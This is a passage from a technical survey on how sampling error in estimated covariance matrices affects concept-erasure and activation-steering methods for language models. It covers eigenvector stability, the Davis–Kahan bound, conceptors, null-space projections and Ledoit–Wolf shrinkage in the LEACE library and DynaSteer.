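SPLINCE's extra condition also makes the edit larger. If φ is the angle between δ and δ_y after whitening, the average squared edit is 1/sin²φ times that of LEACE, or 4 times at 30°. A strong association between the concept and the task tends to make the angle small, and the reading direction then depends on a small difference between two noisy estimates. But Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE for these cases, and in their classification experiments its advantage over LEACE grew with the association. They acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort activations and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

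Even at the last layer, the model's behaviour can change while the covariance stays fixed. In the experiment with professions, SPLINCE increased the effect of the factual score from 15.7 to 24.3 in Llama 2 7B but reduced it from 19.0 to 13.4 in Llama 3 8B.

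## When can estimated eigenvectors and subspaces be trusted?

Several steering and erasure methods use the eigenvectors of an estimated covariance matrix, usually the few directions along which activations vary most. An estimated eigenvector is reliable only if the variance along it is well above both the next eigenvalues and the noise in thousands of other directions. Otherwise it can point in almost any direction, even if every entry of the matrix is nearly right. Several eigenvectors can together span the right subspace even if each one is wrong, so reliability also depends on whether a method uses single eigenvectors or the whole subspace.

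### Two close eigenvalues

Suppose two coordinates have variances of 2.1 and 2.0 and don't covary, but a sample gives them a small covariance of 0.1:

Σ = [[2.1, 0], [0, 2.0]], Σ̂ = [[2.1, 0.1], [0.1, 2.0]].

An error of this size is typical for about 420 Gaussian examples. The true top eigenvector is (1, 0). The estimated one is rotated by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2ε/(λ₁ − λ₂),

where ε is the error in the covariance and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. Here tan 2θ is 2, so the eigenvector is off by 32°. If the variances were 4 and 2, the same error would rotate it by only 3°. If they were equal, every direction in the plane would be an eigenvector of Σ, and an error in the covariance alone would produce a 45° axis however small it was.

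For small errors the angle is about ε/(λ₁ − λ₂), and with n Gaussian examples ε has a standard deviation of √(λ₁λ₂/n). The same reasoning applies to every pair of eigenvectors in a larger matrix. The squared length that the estimate of eigenvector j picks up from the true eigenvector i is on average about

λᵢλⱼ / (n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²).

Most of the error therefore comes from neighbours with similar eigenvalues, unless the more distant directions are very numerous.

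### The Davis–Kahan bound

The Davis–Kahan theorem turns this into a guarantee. The version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove is the easiest to apply. If θ is the angle between the true and estimated j-th eigenvectors, then

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The numerator contains the spectral-norm error from the section on covariance matrices, and the denominator is the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors, only the gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ matters, and the numerator gains a factor of √k. The left side becomes the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces.

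The theorem makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. It requires a gap between true eigenvalues, whereas the usual older version requires a gap between true and sample eigenvalues, which is awkward to check in advance. In the example with variances of 4 and 2, the bound is 0.1 and the actual sine is 0.05. With variances of 2.1 and 2.0, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1.

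The Davis–Kahan theorem is useful for identifying which eigenvalue gap matters, but not for planning a dataset. Its bound has to hold for the worst possible error, so it greatly overstates the number of examples needed when errors are random. For the earlier power-law spectrum (d = 4,096, k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−0.75), effective rank 29), adding up the pairwise leaks shows that the top eigenvector needs roughly 700 Gaussian examples to reach a squared cosine of 0.95, and the tenth needs roughly 15,000. Combining Davis–Kahan with the earlier bound on the spectral norm would give about 57,000 and 60 million.

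### When noise hides a direction completely

Even a direction with no close neighbour can be impossible to estimate if there are enough weaker directions around it. The standard model for this, the spiked covariance model, gives one direction a variance of ℓ and all the others a variance of 1. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the result for large d and n, which goes back to several papers from 2007 to 2009. The top sample eigenvector carries information about the true direction only if

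ℓ > 1 + √γ,

and its squared cosine with that direction is then

cos² = (1 − γ/(ℓ−1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ−1)).

*Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that below the threshold, the estimate becomes perpendicular to the true direction in the limit. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) notes that researchers also call this effect "retarded learning", because the first examples provide no information about the direction.

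For ℓ = 5, d = 4,096 and n = 500, γ is 8.2 and the threshold is 3.9. ℓ is above the threshold, but the cosine between the estimated and true eigenvectors is only 0.40, an angle of 66°. The table gives cosines calculated from the formula for other cases.

| Examples | Threshold for ℓ | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
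| 4,096 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 40,960 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The size of a sample eigenvalue is a poor guide to whether its eigenvector can be trusted. At n = 500, a direction with ℓ = 5 produces a top sample eigenvalue of about 15.2, while pure noise produces one of about 14.9, the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge. A direction that appears to have fifteen times the background variance may therefore be only noise.

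Rice estimates the true variance by inverting the relation between true and sample eigenvalues. For a sample eigenvalue λ above the noise edge, the estimate is the larger root of ℓ² − (λ + 1 − γ)ℓ + λ = 0. The formula above then predicts the cosine from this estimate. In the stock-return data, this separates reliable industry-sector eigenvectors from those barely above the noise. The same calculation would work for activations if the user could estimate the activations' background variance.

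Estimating a direction from the difference between labeled class means avoids the threshold. Suppose two balanced classes have an identity covariance matrix within each class and means that differ by δ. The total covariance then has a variance of ℓ = 1 + ‖δ‖²/4 along δ and 1 in every orthogonal direction. By the cosine rule for mean differences, the estimated difference δ̂ has a squared cosine of 1/(1 + γ/(ℓ−1)) with δ. The eigenvector formula multiplies this by 1 − γ/(ℓ−1)², which lowers the squared cosine because the eigenvector doesn't use the labels. For ℓ = 5 and 500 examples, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.57 and the eigenvector has 0.40. With 250 examples, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.44 and the eigenvector has 0.

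The background of real activations is far from flat. From the earlier formula for eigenvalues outside the bulk, the general condition for detecting a direction of variance ℓ is

Σⱼ λⱼ²/(ℓ − λⱼ)² < n,

where the sum runs over the other true eigenvalues. This reduces to ℓ > 1 + √γ when they all equal 1. Directions with little variance add almost nothing to the sum, so a few hundred examples can be plenty for the dominant directions of a language model. A concept with a moderate variance has the opposite problem. Many unrelated directions vary about as much as it does, so no single sample eigenvector is likely to isolate it. As *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) emphasises, the outcome depends jointly on sample size, dimension and the size of the leading eigenvalues. The ratio of d to n isn't enough to predict it.

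### Unstable eigenvectors in a stable subspace

Suppose two directions have variances of 50 and 49 and the other 4,094 have a variance of 1. With 4,096 examples, both leading sample eigenvectors lie within about 8° of the plane spanned by the first two directions. But the gap between their variances is 1, while the sampling error is about 1.1 for each variance and 0.8 for the covariance between them, so the two eigenvectors can easily rotate by 30° within the plane or swap places. This would hardly affect a method that projects onto the plane or removes it, but steering along the first eigenvector could have quite different effects from one sample to the next.

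Loukas (2017), in *The spectral leaking phenomenon in principal component estimation*, shows the same pattern on real data, using images of the handwritten digit 9 with 784 pixels each. The paper compares one leading eigenvector estimated from random subsets of images with eigenvectors computed from a separate reference set. The squared cosine between the estimate and the corresponding reference eigenvector stayed well below 1. Most of the remainder lay along reference eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues, even with far fewer images than pixels. The error was much smaller if the estimate only had to lie in the span of a few neighbouring eigenvectors. The reference set contained only about 1,000 images, so some of the measured error comes from the reference eigenvectors themselves.

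A subspace is unstable if its boundary falls between close eigenvalues, or if it includes directions below the detection threshold. If the true variances are 50 and 5 and n is 500, the first estimated eigenvector has a cosine of 0.92 with the true one, and the second has a cosine of 0.40. A user who keeps both gets one good direction and one that is mostly noise. The power-law spectrum has no large gap after the first few eigenvalues, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the directions near it will move in and out of the subspace from sample to sample.

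### Choosing how many directions to keep

Keeping too few directions can discard the concept. In the eight-example case from the beginning, the top eigenvector of the within-class covariance holds 87% of the variance, but a Fisher direction that used only that eigenvector would separate the classes by 2.1 standard deviations instead of 4. The low-variance direction contributes most of the discriminability because the noise along it is so small. An eraser with this truncated reading direction would still equalise the class means, but its average squared edit would be 7.6, compared with 5 for LEACE and 6 for orthogonal projection.

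Common rules for choosing the rank are based only on variance. One keeps enough directions to explain 99% of it. For the power-law spectrum, that would take about 3,950 of the 4,096 true directions, but a covariance matrix from 25 examples has at most 24 nonzero eigenvalues, so the rule would keep at most 24, and the chosen rank would depend mainly on the sample size. Another rule sets the rank at the "elbow" in a plot of the eigenvalues. This is subjective, and Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* that it is inaccurate in high dimensions.

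Uppaal and colleagues tried to make models produce less toxic text by removing a "toxic subspace" from the weights. To estimate the subspace's rank, they used ScreeNot, a method for finding the rank that gives the best low-rank approximation of noisy data. With 50 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and a maximum rank of 10, ScreeNot's estimate was usually 2 or 3 and sometimes 4 or 5, depending on the layer. They treated this estimate as a starting point, because the best approximation of the data may not contain exactly the toxic directions. They chose the final rank by cross-validation, which gave 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for the larger models.

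Their results also show how editing the wrong directions can damage a model. After they removed the direction of the average non-toxic activation in GPT-2, the first two singular vectors of the pair differences corresponded mostly to swear words. The third and fourth corresponded to disclaimers and political vocabulary, which the edit should leave alone. Including the average activation's direction in the edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 32.5 to 94.9, and the model produced nonsense. Toxicity fell further, from 27% to 10%, so the damaged model would have scored better on a test of toxicity alone.

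### Principal components of pair differences

Principal-component steering uses a single eigenvector, so rotation within a subspace changes the steering direction. If the pair differences are centred first, the direction in which they vary most may also be very different from the direction of their original mean.

Without centring, the matrix is Σ_Δ + δδᵀ, where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the pair differences. If δ is perpendicular to the directions that dominate Σ_Δ, the top eigenvector is close to δ only if ‖δ‖² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of Σ_Δ. Dividing tr(Σ_Δ) by both sides shows that this is equivalent to the effective rank of Σ_Δ being greater than the noise ratio ρ. For the values of ρ implied by Braun's data, roughly 3 to 24, this condition may or may not hold. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, so the user still needs labels to know which way to steer.

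Im and Li compared the mean difference with the principal component of differences on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using the same layer for both. The mean difference performed better on all seven. For refusal, it gave the intended answer an average probability of 88%, compared with 64% for the principal component. For survival instinct, the figures were 62% and 55%. When they plotted activations for corrigibility, the two classes separated in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. The principal component seems to be the wrong quantity to estimate here, so more examples would only make its estimate more precise.

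One advantage of taking the principal component is that it tolerates swapped labels. Swapping the labels of a pair only changes the sign of its difference, which leaves the uncentred matrix unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues swapped up to half of their labels with almost no effect on the edit, whereas swapping half would have reduced a mean difference to zero. This helps most when removing a subspace, because the sign doesn't matter there.

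### Spectral editing

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) uses singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) computes the covariance between a model's activations and its activations for positive demonstrations, such as truthful answers, and does the same for negative demonstrations. SEA keeps the directions that covary most with the positive activations and removes those that covary most with the negative ones.

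Yu and colleagues also prove a bound for singular vectors, which requires a gap between the squared singular values at the cutoff. SEA keeps enough directions to explain at least 99% of the variance, without checking for a gap. It reportedly improves results with only 25 demonstrations, but a matrix computed from 25 demonstrations has at most 25 nonzero singular values. The subspace therefore has at most 25 directions, and those near the cutoff are probably unstable.

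A gain in task scores doesn't show that a new set of demonstrations would yield the same subspace. The gains have also been hard to reproduce on other tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) used SEA as a baseline for making Llama-3.1-8B express emotions. SEA raised the score from 16.5 to 17.7 out of 100, while adding the mean difference raised it to 58.6. Either an unstable subspace or the design of the method could explain SEA's small gain. The paper's own method also has a hard cutoff, since it projects a mean difference onto the leading eigenvectors (32 by default) of a contrast between classes.

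### Conceptors

Conceptors avoid the cutoff by weighting directions gradually. A conceptor is the matrix

C = Σ̂(Σ̂ + κI)⁻¹,

which multiplies the component along each sample eigenvector by λ/(λ + κ). Directions with a variance well above κ pass almost unchanged, and those well below it nearly vanish. Users set κ through a parameter called the aperture, which equals 1/√κ. (Some versions don't subtract the mean before computing Σ̂.)

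This helps because the error in the conceptor can be bounded without an eigenvalue gap. The difference between the conceptors for Σ̂ and Σ is κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ̂ − Σ)(Σ̂ + κI)⁻¹, and each inverse has spectral norm at most 1/κ, so the error is at most ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖/κ. Two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues get similar weights, so rotating them into each other barely changes the conceptor.

With a large κ, however, a conceptor can be stable because it does very little. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted conceptors for seven traits, such as sycophancy, in three models. They tried to suppress each trait by multiplying an activation's deviation from the trait's mean by 2(I − C). At an aperture of 0.05, where κ is 400, the largest weight in any of the 21 conceptors was 0.17, so the edit lengthened deviations in every direction. Replacing C with zero changed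 more than half of the 480 responses they compared, but had no consistent effect on how strongly the responses expressed the trait. At an aperture of 2, the conceptor had a much larger effect on the activations, but Razdan and Balamurugan didn't test the resulting text.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, fitted conceptors on 200 sentences per concept, half from each pole, such as positive and negative sentiment. They report that the ten leading directions capture at least 95% of the squared length of the mean difference for sentiment in two Gemma models. But the directions and the mean difference δ̂ were estimated from the same sentences, and the error in δ̂ is part of the variation in those sentences, so the figure could be lower for a mean difference estimated from new sentences.

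They also compare the ten-dimensional subspaces of different concepts. The average squared cosine of the principal angles is about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. Sampling error lowers these overlaps. For example, two independent estimates that each have a cosine of 0.40 with the same true direction have a cosine of about 0.16 with each other. To interpret an overlap of 0.19, we would need to know the overlap between subspaces estimated from two independent samples for the same concept. The nearest available figure is the overlap of 0.50 to 0.67 between the two poles of a concept, which suggests that noise doesn't account for all of the difference between concepts. But the sentences come in contrasting pairs with related content, so the two poles aren't independent samples.

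### Null-space projections

A null-space projection deletes a whole subspace from the activations or from the weights that write to them. Uppaal and colleagues delete it from the weights. They apply the Davis–Kahan theorem to their model to bound the error in their subspace by a constant times the size of the noise divided by the k-th singular value of the signal. They expect the bound to improve with more pairs and with more dimensions. The improvement with dimensions assumes that the toxic signal grows as dimensions are added. If the signal's length stays the same, extra dimensions only add noise.

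Strong concepts can still need very little data. On GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, the edit reduced toxicity noticeably with five pairs and substantially with 50. This is plausible for such blatantly toxic text, because under the spiked model, a direction with 50 times the background variance, estimated from 50 examples, would have a cosine of 0.84 with the true direction.

They also repeated the edit on three random samples of 500 pairs. Across samples, the standard deviation was 0.3 for perplexity and 0.9 percentage points for the toxicity rate. When they included the direction of the average activation, the standard deviations rose to 14.5 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively. This is some of the best evidence available on resampling, but it covers only the edited model's behaviour. The subspaces could vary more than the results do, especially if they differ in directions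 the model hardly uses.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats. Because that direction usually differs from δ̂, one round doesn't equalise the class means, even on the fitting sample. With fewer examples than dimensions, each new classifier can separate the training examples by fitting noise, so further rounds increasingly remove directions unrelated to the concept.

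Razdan and Balamurugan fitted both INLP and LEACE on 120 examples in models with 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. Newly trained classifiers had an average balanced accuracy of 89% before erasure. This fell to 66% after LEACE removed one direction and to 67% after INLP removed 20. Removing 20 random directions left accuracy at 89%, so INLP's directions did contain information about the concept, but removing 20 of them erased no more than LEACE did with one. Both methods left accuracy well above the 50% expected from complete erasure, as the earlier leakage formula would lead us to expect with so few examples.

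Direct measurements of how far such subspaces move between samples are hard to find for language models. Refitting the subspace on resampled data and computing the principal angles would be the equivalent of Braun's convergence test for mean differences. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model toward a chosen language, defines such a score as one minus the average sine of the angles between each refitted subspace and a reference. For principal-component steering, SEA and conceptors, the evidence discussed here consists of task scores and comparisons between concepts, which can't replace direct measurements of subspace stability.

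### Why LEACE doesn't depend on single eigenvectors

LEACE uses the whole inverse covariance matrix. In terms of sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors, this is

Σ̂⁻¹ = Σⱼ v̂ⱼv̂ⱼᵀ/λ̂ⱼ,

where the Σ on the right denotes a sum over all directions. If two eigenvalues are close, their eigenvectors get almost the same weight, and rotating one into the other barely changes the total. In the example with variances of 2.1 and 2.0, the estimated eigenvectors were off by 32°, but the inverse changes only from

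[[0.476, 0], [0, 0.500]] to [[0.477, −0.024], [−0.024, 0.501]].

Its largest error is about 5% of the diagonal entries. LEACE therefore needs neither an eigenvalue gap nor a choice of rank.

Inverting the full sample covariance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest sample eigenvalues, which fall far below the true values when n is close to d. Dropping these directions would mean choosing a rank again, and could discard directions that separate the classes well. Adding a constant κ to every eigenvalue before inverting limits their weight without a cutoff. By the same calculation as for conceptors, the error in (Σ̂ + κI)⁻¹ for a fixed κ is at most ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖/κ², whatever the gaps between eigenvalues. A larger κ makes the inverse more stable but moves it further from the Σ⁻¹ that LEACE is meant to use.

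## How far does Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage repair the estimate?

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance with a weighted average of that covariance and a simple matrix, usually a multiple of the identity. The result has an inverse even when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, and the edits computed from it are often much smaller. But the standard formulas for the weight minimise a kind of error that matters little for an inverse. They can shrink far too little when one direction accounts for much of the variance, which is common in language models. Shrinkage also leaves the error in the mean difference unchanged, so it doesn't reduce leakage.

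### The weight that minimises squared error

The usual form is

Σ̂_α = (1−α)Σ̂ + αm̂I, with m̂ = tr(Σ̂)/d.

Shrinkage replaces each sample eigenvalue λ with (1−α)λ + αm̂, where m̂ is the average sample variance per direction. Large eigenvalues shrink, small ones grow, and the sum of all eigenvalues stays the same. An eigenvalue of zero becomes αm̂, so no estimated variance can be lower than that. Apart from a constant factor, which cancels in LEACE, this equals adding κ = αm̂/(1−α) to every eigenvalue. The reading direction is Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ at α = 0 and δ̂ at α = 1, where the eraser becomes an orthogonal projection.

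In 2004, the statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed choosing the α that minimises the expected squared Frobenius error, which is the sum of the squared errors of all the matrix entries. To derive it, treat m̂ as equal to the true average variance m. The error then has two parts:

Σ̂_α − Σ = (1−α)(Σ̂ − Σ) + α(mI − Σ).

The sampling error Σ̂ − Σ is zero on average and the other part is fixed, so their product vanishes on average, which leaves

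E‖Σ̂_α − Σ‖²_F = (1−α)²b² + α²a².

In this formula, b² = E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖²_F is the sampling noise and a² = ‖Σ − mI‖²_F is the squared distance between the truth and the simple matrix. The minimum is at

α = b²/(a² + b²),

where the expected error equals (1−α)b². The best α is therefore also the share of the squared error that shrinkage removes. For Gaussian activations, b² is (tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²)/n, ignoring the examples lost to estimating means.

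In the eight-example case from the beginning, tr(Σ) is 3 and tr(Σ²) is 7, so b² = 16/8 = 2, a² = 7 − 9/2 = 2.5 and α = 0.44. If Σ̂ happens to equal Σ, shrinkage moves the reading direction from (1, −1) to (1, −0.45), about halfway to δ. The average squared edit is 5.3, compared with 5 for LEACE and 6 for orthogonal projection. Shrinkage makes the edit slightly larger than LEACE's in this case, but it protects against samples in which Σ̂ is badly wrong.

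### Estimating the weight from data

The formula for α uses the unknown Σ, so a user has to estimate both terms. The denominator a² + b² equals E‖Σ̂ − mI‖²_F, and ‖Σ̂ − m̂I‖²_F estimates it directly. For b², Ledoit and Wolf use the scatter of single examples:

b̂² = (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − Σ̂‖²_F,

where the xᵢ are the activations after centring and the first Σ on the right denotes a sum. Since Σ̂ is the average of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, its variance is the variance of one such matrix divided by n, which is what b̂² estimates. If b̂² exceeds the denominator, α is capped at 1.

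Oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS), which Chen and colleagues published in 2010, assumes Gaussian data instead. It inserts a shrunk estimate into the Gaussian formula for α, uses the new α to shrink again, and repeats until α stops changing. The limit has a closed form, which for large d is

α = (tr(Σ̂²) + (tr Σ̂)²) / ((n+1)(tr(Σ̂²) − (tr Σ̂)²/d)).

Rao–Blackwell Ledoit–Wolf averages the original Ledoit–Wolf estimate over all Gaussian samples that share the same Σ̂. Its formula is almost identical, with n + 2 in place of n + 1.

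Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, replace b̂² with (tr Σ̂)²/n. Their proof uses random matrix theory and needs neither Gaussian data nor the eighth moments that Ledoit and Wolf's proof requires. In their simulations, the two estimators did about equally well, and a better target helped more than a better formula for α. The true variances were 0.1, 5 and 10 in three blocks. A target with values of 1, 2 and 3, which only ranked the blocks correctly, improved on the identity by about 40% with three examples per dimension.

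That result suggests that a user with few labelled examples could shrink the activation covariance toward one estimated from plentiful unlabelled text, instead of toward the identity, because their formula accepts any fixed positive-definite target. None of the studies discussed here has tested this on language models.

Nonlinear shrinkage, which Ledoit and Wolf published in 2012, drops the restriction to a single α. It keeps the sample eigenvectors v̂ⱼ but gives each its own corrected eigenvalue. The ideal value under Frobenius loss is v̂ⱼᵀΣv̂ⱼ, the true variance along that sample eigenvector, and the method estimates it from the relationship between the true and sample spectra. In the earlier Marchenko–Pastur case with 8,192 examples, the sample eigenvalues ran from 0.086 to 2.91 although every true variance was 1, so the ideal correction sets them all to 1. Linear shrinkage can match this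 when all true variances are equal, but when they differ it still applies the same straight-line correction to every eigenvalue.

Shrinkage can help a great deal when examples are scarce. In *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, Bartz and Müller (2013) trained linear discriminant classifiers, which use the Fisher direction, to recognise spoken letters from 617 features. With 500 training examples, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised accuracy from 75.8% to 88.9%. With 5,000 examples, it raised accuracy only from 94.1% to 94.3%.

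Steering results have been less encouraging. Razdan and Balamurugan used OAS shrinkage to compute Fisher steering directions from 100 examples per class. These directions beat the plain mean difference in only 2 of 21 combinations of model and trait, on a score that combines trait suppression with text coherence.

### Shrinkage in the LEACE library and in DynaSteer

EleutherAI's concept-erasure library, the standard software for LEACE, adopted shrinkage in June 2023. Nora Belrose, the lead author of *LEACE*, announced the change in a GitHub issue opened on 22 June for a related project, *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* (norabelrose, 2023), saying that shrinkage makes covariance estimates robust to small samples. The library first used Rao–Blackwell Ledoit–Wolf. Later in the discussion, Belrose recommended the estimator of Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya because it doesn't assume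 a distribution, and reported having just switched the library to it.

The code first posted in the issue computes tr(Σ̂²) incorrectly. It sums the squares of only the diagonal entries, which leaves out the covariances between coordinates. If a dominant direction is spread evenly over all coordinates, the diagonal entries are nearly equal, the denominator of the formula is nearly zero, and α goes to its maximum of 1. LEACE would then become an orthogonal projection without any warning. The code posted for the replacement estimator correctly sums the squares of all entries.

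The package page, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, doesn't mention shrinkage in its description of version 0.2.4. Anyone comparing LEACE results should check the source code of the installed version and report whether shrinkage was on. A test on the fitting data won't show this, because any positive-definite matrix gives exact erasure there.

DynaSteer, a method for steering models toward correct reasoning, uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for its steering directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, collected activations at sentences where the model was uncertain how to continue and sampled ten continuations from each. They labelled an activation true if all ten continuations reached the right answer and false if none did, and discarded the rest. DynaSteer then clusters the examples by reasoning pattern and computes a Fisher direction Σ̂_α⁻¹δ̂ in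 each cluster.

DynaSteer does this separately for selected attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. A head's output in these models has 128 dimensions, so its covariance is much easier to estimate than that of a whole activation. DynaSteer takes α from Ledoit–Wolf but shrinks toward I rather than m̂I, so the amount of shrinkage depends on the scale of the activations. If their average variance is 0.01, the target is a hundred times too large.

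With DynaSteer, Qwen3-1.7B solved 74.8% of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 72.6% when Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the Fisher direction with the mean difference. The Fisher version also did better on the other four benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5 percentage points. The researchers didn't compare shrunk with unshrunk covariances, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on shrinkage.

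They also varied the number of clusters. Accuracy on the same 500 problems was 72.8% with one cluster, 74.8% with five and 72.4% with eight. They attribute the drop at eight to unstable covariance estimates, because each cluster has fewer examples. This is plausible, but smaller clusters also make δ̂ noisier, which shrinkage doesn't correct. The drop is only 12 problems, so it could also be chance.

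### What goes wrong with one dominant direction

Suppose activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 4,096 in one direction and 1 in every other. The dominant direction then holds half the total variance, a smaller share than in any of the ten models that Delisle and Tan measured. With n = 1,000 Gaussian examples, b² is about 84,000 and a² is about 16.8 million, so α is only 0.005.

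About 3,100 directions don't vary at all in the sample. The average variance m is 2, so shrinkage raises their variance from zero to 0.005 × 2 = 0.01, but the true value is 1. These directions then get a weight of about 100 in the inverse instead of 1. Shrinkage removes only half a percent of the total squared error.

Bartz and Müller prove that the Ledoit–Wolf estimate of α stays accurate even if a few directions dominate, but the best α itself then goes to zero as d and n grow together. Ledoit and Wolf's original assumptions rule this out, because they imply that the largest eigenvalue grows no faster than the fourth root of d. Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya allow growth up to the square root of d. In the datasets Bartz and Müller examined (share prices, handwritten digits, spoken letters and brain recordings), the largest eigenvalue grew roughly in proportion to d.

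The best α is so small because Frobenius loss depends on absolute errors. Each unseen direction has a true variance of 1, so estimating it as zero adds 1 to the squared error, or about 3,100 in total. Raising these variances to the correct value would take α = 0.5, which would also halve the dominant variance and add about 4 million to the squared error. For the inverse, errors in the small variances matter much more. Raising an unseen variance from 0.01 to 1 changes its inverse from 100 to 1, while halving the dominant variance only changes its inverse from 0.0002 to 0.0005.

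The table shows how this affects an eraser. Its last three columns give the factor by which the within-class part of the edit exceeds its minimum, assuming δ is known and perpendicular to the dominant direction. All entries are calculated under the model, not measured.

| Examples | Best α under Frobenius loss | Factor as α approaches 0 | Factor at that α | Factor at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
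| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.0012 | 43 | 10 | 1.08 |
| 4,500 | 0.0011 | 11 | 7.9 | 1.07 |
| 8,192 | 0.0006 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

With 1,000 examples, the inverse is badly wrong but does little harm, because the reading direction lies almost entirely in the unseen directions. These all have the same true variance in this example, so it doesn't matter much which of them the reading direction uses. Near n = d, the standard α removes most of the excess, but the edit's within-class part is still ten times the minimum. At two examples per dimension, the standard α has practically no effect. A weight of 0.5 would nearly eliminate the problem at every sample size, partly because the background variances are equal. If they differed, so much shrinkage would also remove real differences that LEACE could use.

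A stronger dominant direction can also raise the floor, because it increases the average variance m̂. If the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance and n is still 1,000, the floor is about 0.07. At 99.9% it is about 2, which happens to be roughly right. Above 99.9%, the method shrinks the background too much.

Over-shrinkage probably explains why noise in a single electrode lowered accuracy in Bartz and Müller's experiments with brain recordings. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples with 427 features from 61 electrodes, then added noise to one electrode. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation 1,000 times that of a normal feature, accuracy with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage fell from 92.4% to 73.8%. Accuracy without shrinkage stayed at 92.3%, because rescaling a feature doesn't change Fisher scores. Under the Gaussian formula, the floor exceeds the normal variance of 1 once the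 noise has a standard deviation of roughly 100, which is about where accuracy started to fall.

Massive activations cause a different problem because they are rare as well as large. Suppose two massive tokens in a sample of 1,000 produce the same sample variance of 4,096 along the dominant direction. The scatter in b̂² then comes almost entirely from those two tokens, and Ledoit–Wolf gives α ≈ 0.5. With k massive tokens it gives about 1/k. OAS and the estimator of Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya use only Σ̂ and n, so they still give α of about 0.005 and 0.004, just as they would if the variance came from a thousand moderately large values. The choice between these formulas is usually unimportant, but here it can change α by a factor of a hundred. If the eraser won't have to act on token positions with massive activations, the simplest solution is to leave them out before estimating anything.

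### Protecting the dominant direction or changing the loss

Orthogonal-complement shrinkage, which Bartz and Müller introduce in the same paper, keeps the variance along the top sample eigenvector unchanged and applies the usual formula to the directions perpendicular to it. An automatic version repeats this with further eigenvectors as long as the estimated error falls by a clear margin. In the example, the remaining 4,095 directions have equal variances, so the formula gives them an α close to 1, and the unseen directions correctly get a variance of about 1.

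Real activations still have unequal variances outside the dominant direction. For the power-law spectrum used earlier, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−0.75), the Gaussian formula gives α = 0.26 with 1,000 examples. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the floor is 0.0018, close to the smallest true eigenvalue (0.0020) and about half the median (0.0033). Standard shrinkage thus sets a reasonable floor for this kind of spectrum, and may need no change beyond protecting one or two directions.

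In Bartz and Müller's tests, the automatic version worked well on data with this structure. For portfolios of up to 1,200 US shares, estimated from 150 days of returns, standard shrinkage set α to 0.09 on average. The automatic version protected one or two eigenvectors and used 0.75 for the rest. The average absolute deviation of the portfolio's returns was 0.86% with the raw sample covariance, 0.63% with standard shrinkage and 0.54% with the automatic version. In the experiment with the noisy electrode, the automatic version kept accuracy at about 93% at every noise level.

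The protected eigenvectors come from the sample, so the method requires them to be accurate. A variance of 4,096 is far above the detection threshold for 1,000 examples. An eigenvector whose variance is only slightly above the noise would be a poor choice, because its sample variance overestimates the true variance and protecting it would preserve that error. In Bartz and Müller's simulations, protecting more directions than the data supported increased the error.

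Another option is to choose the α that minimises the squared Frobenius error of the inverse, ‖Σ̂_α⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹‖²_F, which is about 0.5 in the 1,000-example case. This loss gives the most weight to low-variance directions, where LEACE and the Fisher direction are most vulnerable to estimation error. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) applies linear shrinkage to the inverse (the precision matrix) itself.

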